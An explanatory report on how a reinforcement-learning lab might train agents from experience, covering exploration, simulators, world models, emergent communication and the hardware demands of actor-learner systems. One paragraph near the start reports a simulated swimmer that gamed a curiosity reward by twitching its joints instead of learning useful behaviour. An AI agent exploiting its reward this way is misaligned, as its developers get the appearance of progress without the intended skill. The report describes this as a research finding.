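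Exploration is a separate problem, because an agent can fail even when rewards are easy to find. Suppose a room has two doors. The left door gives a reward of 1 every time. The right door opens onto a long passage with a much bigger reward at the far end, but the first few steps give nothing. An agent that tries each door once and then keeps choosing the one that gave more will always go left. A common remedy is to add a bonus for novelty, say 2/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has chosen that door. After one visit to each, the left door scores 1 + 2 = 3 and the right door 0 + 2 = 2. After five visits to the left door, its score falls to 1 + 2/√5, about 1.9, and the agent goes back to the right. Similar bonuses for each new stretch of the passage can draw the agent towards the bigger reward.

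Novelty can also be worthless. Sensorimotor AI's *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a simulated swimmer that was rewarded for encountering things it had failed to predict. Instead of playing with a nearby ball, the swimmer stayed where it was and twitched its joints. The twitching was unpredictable enough to keep earning rewards, so training never pushed the swimmer towards more structured behaviour.

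The third difficulty appears when an agent leaves its simulation. Suppose that an agent learns to slide a puck so that it stops 2 metres away. A puck launched at speed v travels

d = v² / (2μg)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures friction. If the simulator sets μ at 0.20, the agent learns to launch at 2.8 metres per second. If μ is really 0.25, the puck stops after 1.6 metres. An agent that must get within 10 centimetres would succeed every time in simulation and never in reality.

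Engineers often deal with differences between a simulator and the real world by varying the simulator. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube in simulations where friction, sizes and masses varied more and more widely as the hand improved. The training amounted to about 13,000 years of simulated experience. A conventional program chose the moves, and the real hand completed the hardest scrambles 20% of the time and easier ones 60% of the time.

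That method works when engineers know roughly what they have got wrong. They can randomise friction because they know that friction exists. A chemistry simulator contains only the chemistry that its programmers put in. An agent could use it to find consequences that nobody has worked out, some of them valuable, as AlphaGo Zero did with the rules of Go, but could not discover that one of the simulator's rules is false. Silver hopes for new science, so his agents will eventually have to run real experiments.

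Sutton is more pessimistic about simulation. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he and his cofounder Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". The robotics researcher Kyle Vedder sees a larger role for simulators. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, he wants robot training to go from reality to a conventional simulator and back. But his robots would first learn by large-scale imitation, a step that Ineffable has dropped.

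### Worlds that a program generates

One way to prepare an agent for an unfamiliar world is to train it in many different ones. DeepMind tried this in XLand, a 3D playground in which a program generates the terrain, objects and goals. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere near a yellow cube, or to keep another player from doing so. DeepMind's *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) reports that each agent in the final generation had taken 200 billion steps across 3.4 million tasks. The agents made some progress on nearly all the generated test tasks that were possible. They also managed parts of some hand-designed games kept out of training, including hide and seek. Wojciech Czarnecki, who now leads Ineffable's science team, co-wrote the paper.

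DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team followed in 2023 with *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. The new tasks had hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. The agent, AdA, had several trials at each task. Its network did not change between trials, but it could remember earlier ones. Training rewarded AdA for its total performance across the trials, so a failed first trial could still lead to a higher total reward if it revealed the rule. AdA learned to experiment early and use what it had found later. The team also chose training tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at the time, which greatly reduces the problem of sparse reward. On new tasks written by people for the test, AdA adapted within minutes, about as fast as human players.

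AdA is the best evidence so far that Ineffable's plan can produce an agent that learns for itself in an unfamiliar place. But the place was unfamiliar only in how it combined familiar elements. The team counted more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, and combining a few simple elements easily produces huge numbers. Suppose a generator has 3 shapes in 10 colours, which makes 30 objects. There are 435 pairs of different objects, and each pair could turn into any of the 30, which gives 13,050 possible rules. A world with five of these rules can take about 3 × 10¹⁸ forms, but an agent that understands that objects can transform when they touch has understood the main thing about all of them.

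A better test is to withhold whole families of tasks. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) does this for agents that practise scientific discovery. Its generator creates every task afresh and pairs each withheld family with a specific related family that the agent has trained on, so researchers can measure how far a skill carries over. A private key protects the test versions, because anyone with the generator could otherwise produce them. Ineffable could publish such a result long before it has a scientific discovery to announce, and the result would be good evidence of whether its simulations are working.

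### Worlds that a network learns

People have to write the rules of a generated world. A world model is a neural network that learns the rules by predicting what will happen after each action. Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed Dreamer, the best-known series of agents that train this way. The agent acts in an environment and records what happens. Its world model compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, then learns to predict the next list and the reward. The agent's policy can then practise on these predictions, which is much faster than acting in the environment itself if the environment is slow.

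Errors build up over a sequence of predictions. If each predicted step has a 0.99 probability of being right, a sequence of 15 steps is entirely right with a probability of 0.86, one of 100 steps with a probability of 0.37, and one of 1,000 steps almost never. DreamerV3 therefore predicts only 15 steps at a time and uses a learned estimate of all the reward after that. It was the first system to collect diamonds from scratch without human data in Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building things. The researchers made the reward less sparse by giving it a point for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond.

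Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), obtained diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. Getting a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The system learned its world model from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. Its policy began by imitating the human players, then improved by reinforcement learning inside the world model. It reached a diamond in 0.7% of its test games. The version of Dreamer that used no human data had to play the real game during training.

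Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, can produce a far wider range of worlds. A user describes a place in words, and the network generates it as video at 24 frames a second, responding as the user moves around. DeepMind placed SIMA, its agent for 3D worlds, in these scenes and gave it goals, such as walking to a particular object. DeepMind did not give Genie 3 the goal, and the network generated only what followed from each action. A later version of the agent, SIMA 2, practised in such worlds on tasks that Google's Gemini model proposed and scored.

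Genie-style worlds would solve the problem of variety for Ineffable, but they have two serious drawbacks for its plan. First, Genie 3 stayed consistent for only a few minutes at launch, and DeepMind said it had trouble with several independent agents in one world. Silver wants agents that collaborate, and he and Sutton imagined them learning for months or years. Second, these networks learn from video, much of which people made, so an agent trained inside one would still depend on human data even if it never read any text. Scoring its behaviour with an LLM would add more human data.

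Whether that matters depends on why Ineffable avoids human data. Film of a falling stone contains no human opinion about why stones fall, so it doesn't impose the limit that Silver worries about, whereas film of somebody playing Minecraft contains human habits. Ineffable could accept the first kind of recording and refuse the second without contradicting itself.

### Agents that choose what to explore

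A simulated world also needs rewards. When there is little or no outside reward, researchers can give the agent an internal one for learning about its surroundings. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) compares 24 such rewards under the same conditions, using Dreamer as the basis. It sorts them into curiosity, which rewards surprise or uncertainty; entropy, which rewards visiting rarely seen situations; and competency, which rewards having reliable effects on the world.

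The hardest test was Craftax, a simple game similar to Minecraft, which the agent saw only as images. The agent explored for 5 million steps, guided only by its internal reward, while a world model learned from what the agent found. A separate policy then learned the game's tasks inside that model. The best combination achieved 51% of the score of an agent trained directly on the tasks. Many of the methods reached 100% on a set of simpler problems, in which simulated bodies had to move and balance using readings from their own joints.

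The ranking also changed from world to world. Plain curiosity about prediction errors, which had left the swimmer twitching, did especially well in Craftax. Many entropy and competency methods that had beaten random behaviour in the simulated bodies did no better than random there. So a lab with many kinds of world can't count on one exploration reward to work in all of them. Keller and colleagues also found that more practice inside a finished world model could improve a policy's first results in Craftax but make it worse at adapting to new experience afterwards. Any company that plans to train in simulation first and move to reality later could face the same problem.

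People seem to change motives as they explore. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared adults and children aged 8 to 12 with AI agents in Crafter, the game on which Craftax is based. In both people and agents, the variety of situations they visited rose quickly and then levelled off, while their influence over the game kept growing. Among the children, progress correlated more closely with variety and influence than with the amount of new information. These correlations do not establish that rewarding variety first and influence later would make a better agent, but the idea is easy to test in simulation.

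In November 2026 the AI company Induction Labs reported an experiment outside games, in a computer terminal, the text window where a user types commands. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026), the company's model chose what to explore and produced up to five times more diverse states. Induction then trained a world model of the terminal on this experience. The resulting system beat GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in the year, on a terminal benchmark kept out of its training. Other developers have relied on collecting such data. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a set of language models that imitate terminals, browsers and phones, gathered public recordings of terminal sessions, logs of agents using tools, and runs by its own agents.

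The experiment supports the idea that a model can find useful training data for itself. A terminal is especially well suited to this because the computer always returns the true result of a command, so there is no gap between simulation and reality. The evidence for a superlearner is much weaker. IBTimes UK says that the model used no human-supervised data "in that stage", so other stages may have used plenty. The company's Photon-1 had learned from 18 years of computer demonstration video, according to gmagazine. A large number of diverse states may also include many useless ones, since a terminal can produce endless new error messages. And a specialist model can beat GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, in its specialty without being more capable overall.

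A much smaller experiment comes closer to what Silver has in mind. In *The Artificial Experimentalist*, Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026) built an agent called CARL that works in Lenia, a simulated world of cells whose simple rules can produce lifelike moving patterns. CARL picks a goal at the start of each episode, then adds or removes activity in a few cells at a time to reach it. It found stable moving patterns more often than hand-designed search methods did, and it learned to steer them. What it learned also worked under some conditions outside its training. This is a kind of experimental science done by reinforcement learning in a simulation, although the researchers still built the generator that proposed CARL's goals and the reward for reaching them.

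LLMs offer a strong alternative here too. In *Schema* (2026), an LLM explores an unfamiliar environment by writing a program that models it. The agent checks the program against all its past observations, uses it to plan, and rewrites it when a prediction fails. Without further training the LLM, this method improved results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions, and on two other tests. The agent can propose a sensible rule after a few observations because the LLM has already learned a great deal about rules and programs, an advantage that Ineffable gives up.

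### Whether agents need other minds

Even a rich simulated world may lack the guidance from other people that humans have from birth. In *The Shape of the Ask*, John Rust (2026) accepts that experience matters but argues that it is not enough, because the world is too complex for any single mind to take in, so somebody has to show a learner what deserves attention. A child sees what other people reach for, avoid and talk about, and so learns what is important before knowing much about the things themselves. Rust makes most of the case in a poem that he had an AI persona write, and he offers no experiment. But the objection is serious and overlaps with Collins's view that scientists need a shared language to agree on what counts as data.

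The natural reply is that agents could be other minds for each other. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) argue in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that general intelligence may arrive as a society of agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any one model. Their essay doesn't test this idea, and the network they describe includes people as well as agents.

Ineffable has some experience to draw on. Kahn notes that Czarnecki worked on DeepMind's agents for capture the flag, a team game set in simulated 3D mazes. Silver was also an author of the 2019 paper on that work, in which a population of 30 agents trained together over about 450,000 games. Each agent developed its own internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag, which made learning easier than it would have been from wins and losses alone. The agents learned to follow teammates and to wait in the opponents'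 base, and they won more often than strong human players. So a population can develop teamwork without human examples, though these agents had no way to send messages and did not need one.

Researchers in emergent communication give agents a communication channel and see whether a language develops. In a typical experiment, one agent sees a target picture and sends a symbol, and another has to pick the target from two pictures. Both get a reward if the choice is right. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2017) showed in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* that agents quickly become good at this. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) found in *How agents see things* that trained agents could also communicate successfully about images of pure random noise. So although the agents seemed to have invented words for things like dogs and chairs, their symbols evidently stood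 for low-level visual features that happened to tell two images apart.

Kottur, Moura, Lee and colleagues (2017) looked for something closer to grammar in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*. They used 64 objects, each with one of four shapes, four colours and four styles. One agent saw an object, and the other had to find out two of its properties by asking. When each agent had 64 symbols, the pair could use a separate symbol for every object. That code was useless for new objects, and they got only 26% right on objects they had not trained on. The researchers then cut the vocabulary to a few symbols and erased the answering agent's memory between questions, so that a symbol had to mean the same thing each time. The score rose to 74%. The agents developed words they could recombine only after the researchers had set up conditions in which a simpler code would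 fail.

The reply to Rust depends on larger populations doing better. In human societies, languages with more speakers do tend to be more regular. Rita, Strub, Grill and colleagues (2022) found in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* that adding identical agents did not reproduce this pattern, but that larger groups developed more stable and structured languages when the agents learned at different speeds. That is encouraging for Ineffable, because differences between agents are easy to create. But the agents used these languages to describe a handful of properties in a guessing game. Nothing in this line of work comes near a language for explaining a theory. If a population did invent one, it would still have to learn a human language, or people would have to learn the invented one.

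Attention to what others are doing may be easier to obtain than language. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), Bhoopchand and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a generated 3D world, without telling it the order. During training, the agent sometimes shared the world with an expert, a program that the researchers had given the correct order. The agent learned through reinforcement learning to follow the expert and to remember the route after the expert had gone. It could then do the same with a human player in a new world, although it had never trained on human data. This is close to what Rust says a child does. But a population that starts from nothing has no expert to follow until one of its members finds the reward alone.

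## Working out what the training demands of computers

Nvidia and Google Cloud both say that learning from experience strains computers differently from pre-training. In May Nvidia named "interconnect, memory bandwidth and serving" as the pressure points, and Google Cloud's release on PR Newswire refers to "fundamentally different demands". Both companies sell products meant to meet these demands, but published measurements from games and LLMs mostly support the claim. A system that makes its own data often spends more computing time running its network than training it. The best mix of hardware, however, varies greatly from one system to another. Ineffable has not disclosed the details that would determine its own mix, such as the size of its networks, how much computing its simulations need and whether its agents will search before they act.

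### One turn of the loop

Because pre-training uses existing text, GPUs can process all the words of a passage at once, and the whole cluster does the same job from start to finish.

A reinforcement-learning agent must act before it can learn, so the GPUs first run its policy to choose an action, which is called inference. The agent can't choose its actions in advance, because each new observation depends on the previous action. Similarly, an LLM writing text must choose each token before it can choose the next.

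This makes the speed of the GPU's memory very important. Suppose a policy has 8 billion weights of 2 bytes each, or 16 gigabytes. To choose one action, the GPU must read every weight from memory. At 8 terabytes a second, that takes 2 milliseconds, so a single agent can take at most 500 actions a second while most of the GPU's arithmetic units sit idle. The GPU can use more of those units by choosing actions for many agents each time it reads the weights. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *TAILROLL*, measured the effect with LLMs on Huawei's Ascend chips. With 256 requests running at once, each advanced half as fast as a request running alone, so the chips produced 128 times as much text in total. Nvidia calls this job of answering many requests efficiently "serving".

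Next, the environment computes the result of the action. Game engines and physics simulators usually run on CPUs, and a slow simulator can leave expensive GPUs idle. If Ineffable uses learned worlds like Genie 3 instead, this computation also runs on the GPUs.

The amount of computation needed for scoring varies widely. A short program can determine who won a game of Go, but testing a piece of software may take minutes of CPU time, and scoring with a neural network needs GPUs.

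Updating the policy is the part of reinforcement learning most like pre-training. The learner processes a large batch of recorded experience in parallel, works out how to change each weight, and needs plenty of memory to hold the intermediate results. When several GPUs share the update, they also have to combine their results over fast links, as in pre-training. Unlike pre-training, reinforcement learning also requires the learner to keep sending its latest weights to all the machines that are generating experience, while those machines send experience back.

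The simplest programs do these jobs one at a time. *SRL* (2023), which describes a system for large-scale reinforcement learning outside LLMs, points out that this uses hardware badly. If acting and simulating take 6 seconds of a 10-second round, the GPUs reserved for training are idle 60% of the time.

### AlphaZero's 5,000 chips

Silver's own AlphaZero shows how lopsided the work can become. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs to play games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network on them. That is a ratio of

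5,000 ÷ 64 ≈ 78 to 1.

A year later, the journal Science published a revised account, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, which lists 16 training chips instead of 64, making the ratio of game-playing chips to training chips about 312 to 1. The two papers may describe different runs, since the training time for Go also changed, from 34 hours to 13 days. The training chips were a newer model than the game-playing ones, so neither ratio is an exact measure of how the computing work was divided, but in both accounts the great majority of the chips were used to play games.

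The reason is AlphaZero's search. Before each move in a training game of chess, the program ran 800 simulations, which took about 40 milliseconds, and nearly every simulation ran the network once. Training lasted nine hours, or 32,400 seconds. If each chip handled one search at a time, the 5,000 chips produced about

5,000 × 32,400 ÷ 0.04 ≈ 4 billion moves.

Silver and colleagues reported 44 million games, which would mean about 92 moves per game, counting both sides. That is a believable length for a chess game, so the estimate is probably close. It implies that the network ran about 3.2 trillion times. Training took 700,000 steps on 4,096 positions each, or 2.9 billion positions, so AlphaZero ran its network more than a thousand times for every position it trained on.

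A superlearner that searched as heavily as AlphaZero would use most of its cluster for inference. Silver's AlphaGo and MuZero also searched before they moved, but AlphaStar did not.

### Actors and learners

AlphaZero's division of labour is an example of a general design in which actors run the policy to generate experience and learners update the policy. Lasse Espeholt, who now heads Ineffable's computing, led the work on two influential versions of this design.

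Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) developed the earlier system, IMPALA, at DeepMind. Each actor runs its own copy of the policy in its environment for a fixed number of steps and puts a record of the observations, actions and rewards in a queue. Then it fetches the latest policy from the learner and starts again. The learner keeps updating the policy with batches of records from the queue, so neither it nor the other actors have to wait for the slowest environment.

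The team compared IMPALA with a design in which every environment had to finish a step before any could begin the next. Both had 48 CPUs and one GPU. In a 3D puzzle with episodes of varying length and slow restarts, the synchronised design processed 5,500 frames a second and IMPALA 24,000, or 4.4 times as many. In a more regular task, IMPALA was only 1.6 times as fast. Much of the gain in the puzzle came from avoiding synchronisation after every step. When the synchronised design waited only once per batch of steps, it reached 17,500 frames a second without a GPU, against 20,500 for IMPALA without one. Asynchronous training therefore helps most where environments take uneven amounts of time and the alternative makes them wait often.

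IMPALA also scaled well, processing 250,000 frames a second with 500 CPUs and one GPU. But the network in these speed tests had only about 1.2 million weights, so it was small enough to run on CPUs. As networks grew, the actors' CPUs spent more of their time running the network and less running the environment.

Copying the policy to every actor also came to use a lot of network bandwidth. *SEED RL* (Espeholt, Marinier and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which actors send 100,000 small images a second, in pieces of 20 steps, and the model takes up 30 megabytes. The actors complete 5,000 pieces a second and fetch a new copy of the model for each. The total traffic is 148 gigabytes a second, of which the images account for only 2 and copies of the model for nearly all the rest.

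SEED RL, which Espeholt's team built at Google, keeps the policy on the learner's machine, and the actors run only the environments. After each step, an actor sends its observation to the learner's machine, where a GPU or TPU runs the policy for many actors together and returns their actions. This cuts traffic by up to 99%, but every step now includes a round trip over the network. To keep the CPUs busy during the wait, the team ran 12 to 16 environments on each four-CPU machine.

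At Google's 2019 prices, the CPUs in a typical IMPALA experiment cost between $7 and $24 an hour, while its GPU cost only $1.46. SEED RL's savings depended on the environment. In 3D mazes it reduced the cost of a billion frames from $90 to $25, or from $236 to $54 with a larger network. In a football game that was slower to simulate, the cost fell only from $553 to $345, because moving the network doesn't speed up the game.

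On a single Nvidia GPU of the time, SEED RL ran at 63% of IMPALA's speed because the GPU had to choose actions as well as train, but it needed only a quarter as many CPUs. Its largest run used 64 TPU cores and 4,160 CPUs, or 65 CPUs per core, to process 2.4 million frames a second. A lab whose simulations need a lot of computation could easily buy too many GPUs and too few CPUs.

The design supports the companies' argument for fast links between the chips that act and the chips that learn, but it doesn't favour Nvidia. *Podracer architectures for scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) made much the same argument for Google's TPUs, which Google also joins into large groups with fast links.

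### Data that goes stale

An asynchronous system trains faster but uses older data. If the learner updates the policy every 2 seconds and an episode lasts 60 seconds, the policy that chose the agent's first actions is 30 updates old by the end of the episode.

Actions after the first age differently in Espeholt's two designs. An IMPALA actor keeps one copy of the policy until it finishes its record, so if the record covered the whole episode, the last action would be as out of date as the first. SEED RL has only one policy, which changes during the episode, so the last action is nearly up to date and the average age is about 15 updates. Both systems reduce the age of the experience by sending it in short pieces. A 4-second piece is only two updates old when the actor finishes it, though it gets older while it waits in the queue.

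Stale data is misleading because it records the results of choices that the agent would no longer make as often. IMPALA corrects for this by giving each recorded action a weight:

weight = min(cap, new probability ÷ old probability)

The old probability is the one the actor's policy gave to the action, and the new probability is the one the learner's policy gives it now. Suppose the old policy went left 10% of the time and right 90%, the new one goes left 40% of the time and right 60%, and the cap is 1.

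- For a recorded right turn, 0.6 ÷ 0.9 is 0.67. This is below the cap, so the turn counts for two-thirds as much as it would have.
- For a recorded left turn, 0.4 ÷ 0.1 is 4. The cap reduces this to 1.

Without the cap, the average would be correct, because each left turn in the old data would count as four under the new policy. But a few rare actions would then have a huge influence on the update. The problem gets worse when the learner multiplies the weights of successive steps, as IMPALA's method does to determine how far back a surprising result should count. Ten steps with a ratio of 4 each would give a combined weight of about a million.

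The cap that provides this stability also adds a bias. In the example, the left turns contribute 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and the right turns contribute 0.9 × 0.67 = 0.6, so the learner is estimating the value of a policy that goes left about 14% of the time (0.1 / 0.7). That is between the old policy's 10% and the new policy's 40%. If the two policies are the same, every weight is 1 and the bias disappears. If the old policy never went left, there are no left turns in the data to reweight. A lab can therefore use somewhat stale data, but the correction gets worse as the policies become more different.

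### Measurements from LLMs

LLM developers have run into the same problems since reinforcement learning became a large part of their work. They call the generating stage "rollout", and several groups have measured its share of training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports shares of 49% and 58% in its own tests and cites earlier results of about 70%, 85% and more than 90%. The same researchers' TAILROLL tests gave 50% to 76%. *BatchGen* (2026), on a system for running models in large batches, reports 60% to 80%. The share rises with the length of the answers, because a model writes them token by token but can train on all the tokens in parallel.

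Answers also vary greatly in length. In one of the TAILROLL workloads, the median answer had 77 tokens, while the longest 1% had more than about 2,700. Most requests took a few seconds, but in one typical round the last took 94 seconds. In *BatchGen*'s example, 16 GPUs generate 256 answers at a time, and for 30% to 80% of the generation time only eight or fewer answers are unfinished, which leaves most of the GPUs idle.

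Asynchronous training lets the learner start training before the last answer arrives. In a system where one set of GPUs generates answers, another trains on them, and each waits for the other, running both stages at once can double the speed if each stage takes half the time. If generating takes 76% of the time, the speedup can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.76, or about 1.3 times, unless the overlap also recovers some of the time lost to long answers.

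DeepSeek now uses asynchronous training for nearly all its reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the change made generation substantially more efficient, though the company gave no figure. The switch took several attempts. One version sent out whole extra batches of prompts, which made the training results fluctuate widely. Another sent a new prompt only after a whole group of answers was complete, so it stalled on the longest answers.

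Asynchronous training does not keep every GPU busy either. In the TAILROLL tests, the machines that generated answers were idle 17% of the time when training was synchronous, 22% when data could be one update old, and 27% when it could be two updates old. The learner no longer had to wait, but each request stayed on the machine that first received it, even when other machines had run out of work. Knowing the length of every answer in advance hardly helped, because the longest answer still had to finish. Moving unfinished answers between machines and stopping some of the longest ones early helped more, cutting the total time per training step by 21% to 22% on long reasoning tasks.

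Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), working mostly at Meta, made the most thorough comparison of asynchronous designs in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used 64 GPUs to generate answers and 16 for training. In one design, the generating GPUs produced a large batch with one version of the model, and the learner then made several updates from it. In the other, the learner sent out new weights after every update, and the generating GPUs switched to them even in the middle of an answer, much as in SEED RL. The learner had to pause if it got more than eight updates ahead. The second design learned considerably more from the same amount of computing, which the researchers attributed to less idle time and fresher data. They describe its effect on the best score a model can reach as slight in the main text, but treat it as important in an appendix.

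The table compares how three systems divided their chips.

| System | Generating experience | Training | Ratio of accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 2017 paper | 5,000 TPUs | 64 TPUs | 78 to 1 |
| SEED RL in 3D mazes | 2 TPU cores and 520 CPUs | 6 TPU cores | 1 to 3 |
| Khatri and colleagues' LLM | 64 GPUs | 16 GPUs | 4 to 1 |

SEED RL needs so few accelerators for acting because its agents run a fairly small network once per action, without a search. Ineffable has no standard ratio of acting to learning hardware to copy, so hardware that can switch between the two would be more useful to it than a fixed split.

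### What more computing buys

A lab about to rent a large cluster also wants to know how much better its system will get with more training. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question for LLMs. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured the pass rate R, the average share of attempts that gave the right answer, on problems they had held back. For a fixed model and set of problems, it followed an S-shaped curve:

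R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

Here C is the computing used so far, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches. M is the amount of computing needed to reach half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Their longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 0.645, a B of 1.70 and an M of about 10,900 GPU-hours. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the share of the possible gain at each stage:

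| GPU-hours | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |

The second half of the run therefore cost as much as the first and added about 5 percentage points. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half only, and it predicted the second half well. A developer with such a curve could stop early and save half the money.

Raising the ceiling is often a better use of computing than getting closer to it. A much larger model had a ceiling of 0.71 and overtook the smaller one using a sixth as much computing for reinforcement learning. Longer answers and bigger batches also raised the ceiling, although they slowed progress at first. So the method that looks best in a small test may be the wrong one for a big cluster.

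One improvement came from reducing a tiny numerical error. The software that generates answers and the software that trains on them do arithmetic slightly differently, so they can give the same token different probabilities even when the weights are identical. This distorts the ratio of new to old probabilities, which the learner uses to correct for stale data. Calculating the network's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the method. In the final version, it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped the larger one.

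### What applies to a superlearner

IMPALA and SEED RL, which were not LLMs, already had stale data, episodes of uneven length, and competition between acting and training. A superlearner will almost certainly have these problems too. Its episodes may vary in length even more than an LLM's answers do if some of its agents play short games while others carry out long simulated experiments.

The percentages from LLMs are much less useful, because they come from models that write long answers and usually get their scores from a quick check. A superlearner could put most of the load on CPUs, if it has slow simulators and a small network, or on GPUs, if it has a large network and a deep search.

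The S-shaped curve is the hardest result to transfer. A pass rate has to level off because it can't go above 100%, but Ineffable hopes for a system that keeps discovering things. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) cites work on scaling in other kinds of reinforcement learning, on board games and on single agents. But Khatri and colleagues' models were pre-trained and could already solve some of the problems when reinforcement learning began. A system that starts with random actions might earn no reward for a long time, and the formula can't predict how long. Ineffable can still copy the procedure of fitting a curve to small runs and checking it on a medium one before paying for a large one.

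Waste in the loop also matters more to Ineffable than to an LLM company. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, 3.75% as much computing as its pre-training. If half of that had been wasted, DeepSeek would have lost less than 2% of the total. LLM developers have since greatly increased the share, but Ineffable does no pre-training, so it would waste half of its training budget if half of the loop sat idle.

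### How failures show

Idle GPUs are the easiest failure to see. Suppose that four machines start generating together and finish after 40, 50, 60 and 94 seconds. They have worked for 244 seconds between them, but the round occupied all four for 94 seconds, or 376 machine-seconds. The idle share is

1 − 244/376 ≈ 35%.

Gholipour and colleagues measured idle shares of 17% to 57% in this way. A lab can reduce the loss by giving idle machines to other experiments, and Ineffable seems to be preparing for this. In its job advertisement *DevOps / Platform Engineer*, the company asks for experience with Google Cloud and with KAI Scheduler and Kueue, two programs that decide which jobs get which GPUs and when. That suggests a cluster shared by many experiments rather than used for one enormous training run.

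Stale data is harder to notice because it can build up while all the machines are busy. Engineers can track how many updates old each record is and what share of importance weights hit the cap. If both keep rising, the actors are falling behind and the learner is training on data from an outdated policy. The usual response is to make the learner wait, as Khatri and colleagues did after eight updates, though this causes some idle time.

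Unstable learning shows up in the reward, sometimes suddenly. Khatri and colleagues found that the share of answers cut off by the length limit was a good early warning. When it reached 10% to 15%, performance usually began to fall and did not recover without intervention. In their stable runs with the 8-billion-parameter model, it stayed below 5% nearly all the time. In a simulation, a rising share of episodes that run out of time could be a similar warning. With one alternative training formula, some runs collapsed midway. The smaller model recovered when training resumed from a saved copy, but the larger one kept collapsing.

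Keeping the machines busier can also produce a worse agent. In one test on Atari games, the SEED RL team nearly doubled the number of environments and quadrupled the size of each training batch, which raised the speed from 260,000 to 440,000 frames a second. But the agent learned less from each frame, and its median score levelled off at about 10 times the human level instead of the nearly 19 times reached at the slower speed. If Ineffable or Google publishes how many frames the new cluster processes, or how much of the time its GPUs are busy, the figure will mean little without a measure of how much the agents improved per GPU-hour.

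## Matching the hardware to the workload

According to PR Newswire, Ineffable's cluster will run on "NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 GPUs", but the NVL72 is a rack that holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, the ordinary processors that work beside them. The error could mislead anyone estimating the cluster's size, because 100 NVL72s would contain 7,200 GPUs.

### Inside the rack

Each Vera CPU has 88 cores and a direct connection to two Rubin GPUs. According to Nvidia's current specifications, each GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory and can read it at 19.2 terabytes a second. The rack therefore has 20.7 terabytes of GPU memory and can read about 1,400 terabytes a second. Its CPUs have 3,168 cores in total and up to 54 terabytes of slower memory.

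Data can move faster within a rack than between racks. NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs, lets each GPU exchange 3 terabytes a second with the others in its rack. A CPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with its pair of GPUs. Traffic to other racks goes through network cards at 0.45 terabytes a second per GPU, less than a sixth of the NVLink speed. These figures count both directions, so a GPU can send data at only half the stated rate.

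Computers do arithmetic faster and use less memory when they use fewer bits for each number, but they round the numbers more coarsely. The table gives speeds in petaflops, or thousands of trillions of calculations a second.

| Precision | One Rubin GPU | Whole rack |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, for inference | 50 | 3,600 |
| 4-bit, for training | 35 | 2,520 |
| 8-bit or 6-bit | 17.5 | 1,260 |
| 16-bit | 4 | 288 |
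| TF32, a shortened 32-bit format | 2 | 144 |
| Full 32-bit | 0.13 | 9.4 |
| 64-bit | 0.033 | 2.4 |

In a footnote, Nvidia marks the 4-bit inference speed as "sparse", which means that the chip skips some multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. The training speeds are "dense", with nothing skipped. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* puts the gain over a Blackwell GPU at 5 times for inference and 3.5 times for training. But Blackwell's dense 4-bit speed is 10 petaflops, so the fivefold gain comes from dividing a sparse number by a dense one, and 3.5 is the fairer figure.

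Nvidia does not list the rack's power, but it says a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs. That comes to 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, or 180 kilowatts per rack, presumably including a share of the cooling and other equipment. Nvidia's figure assumes a power-saving technology called MaxLPS. Google was still exploring it in October, according to ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (2026), so Google's racks may need more power.

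### The gain over Grace Blackwell

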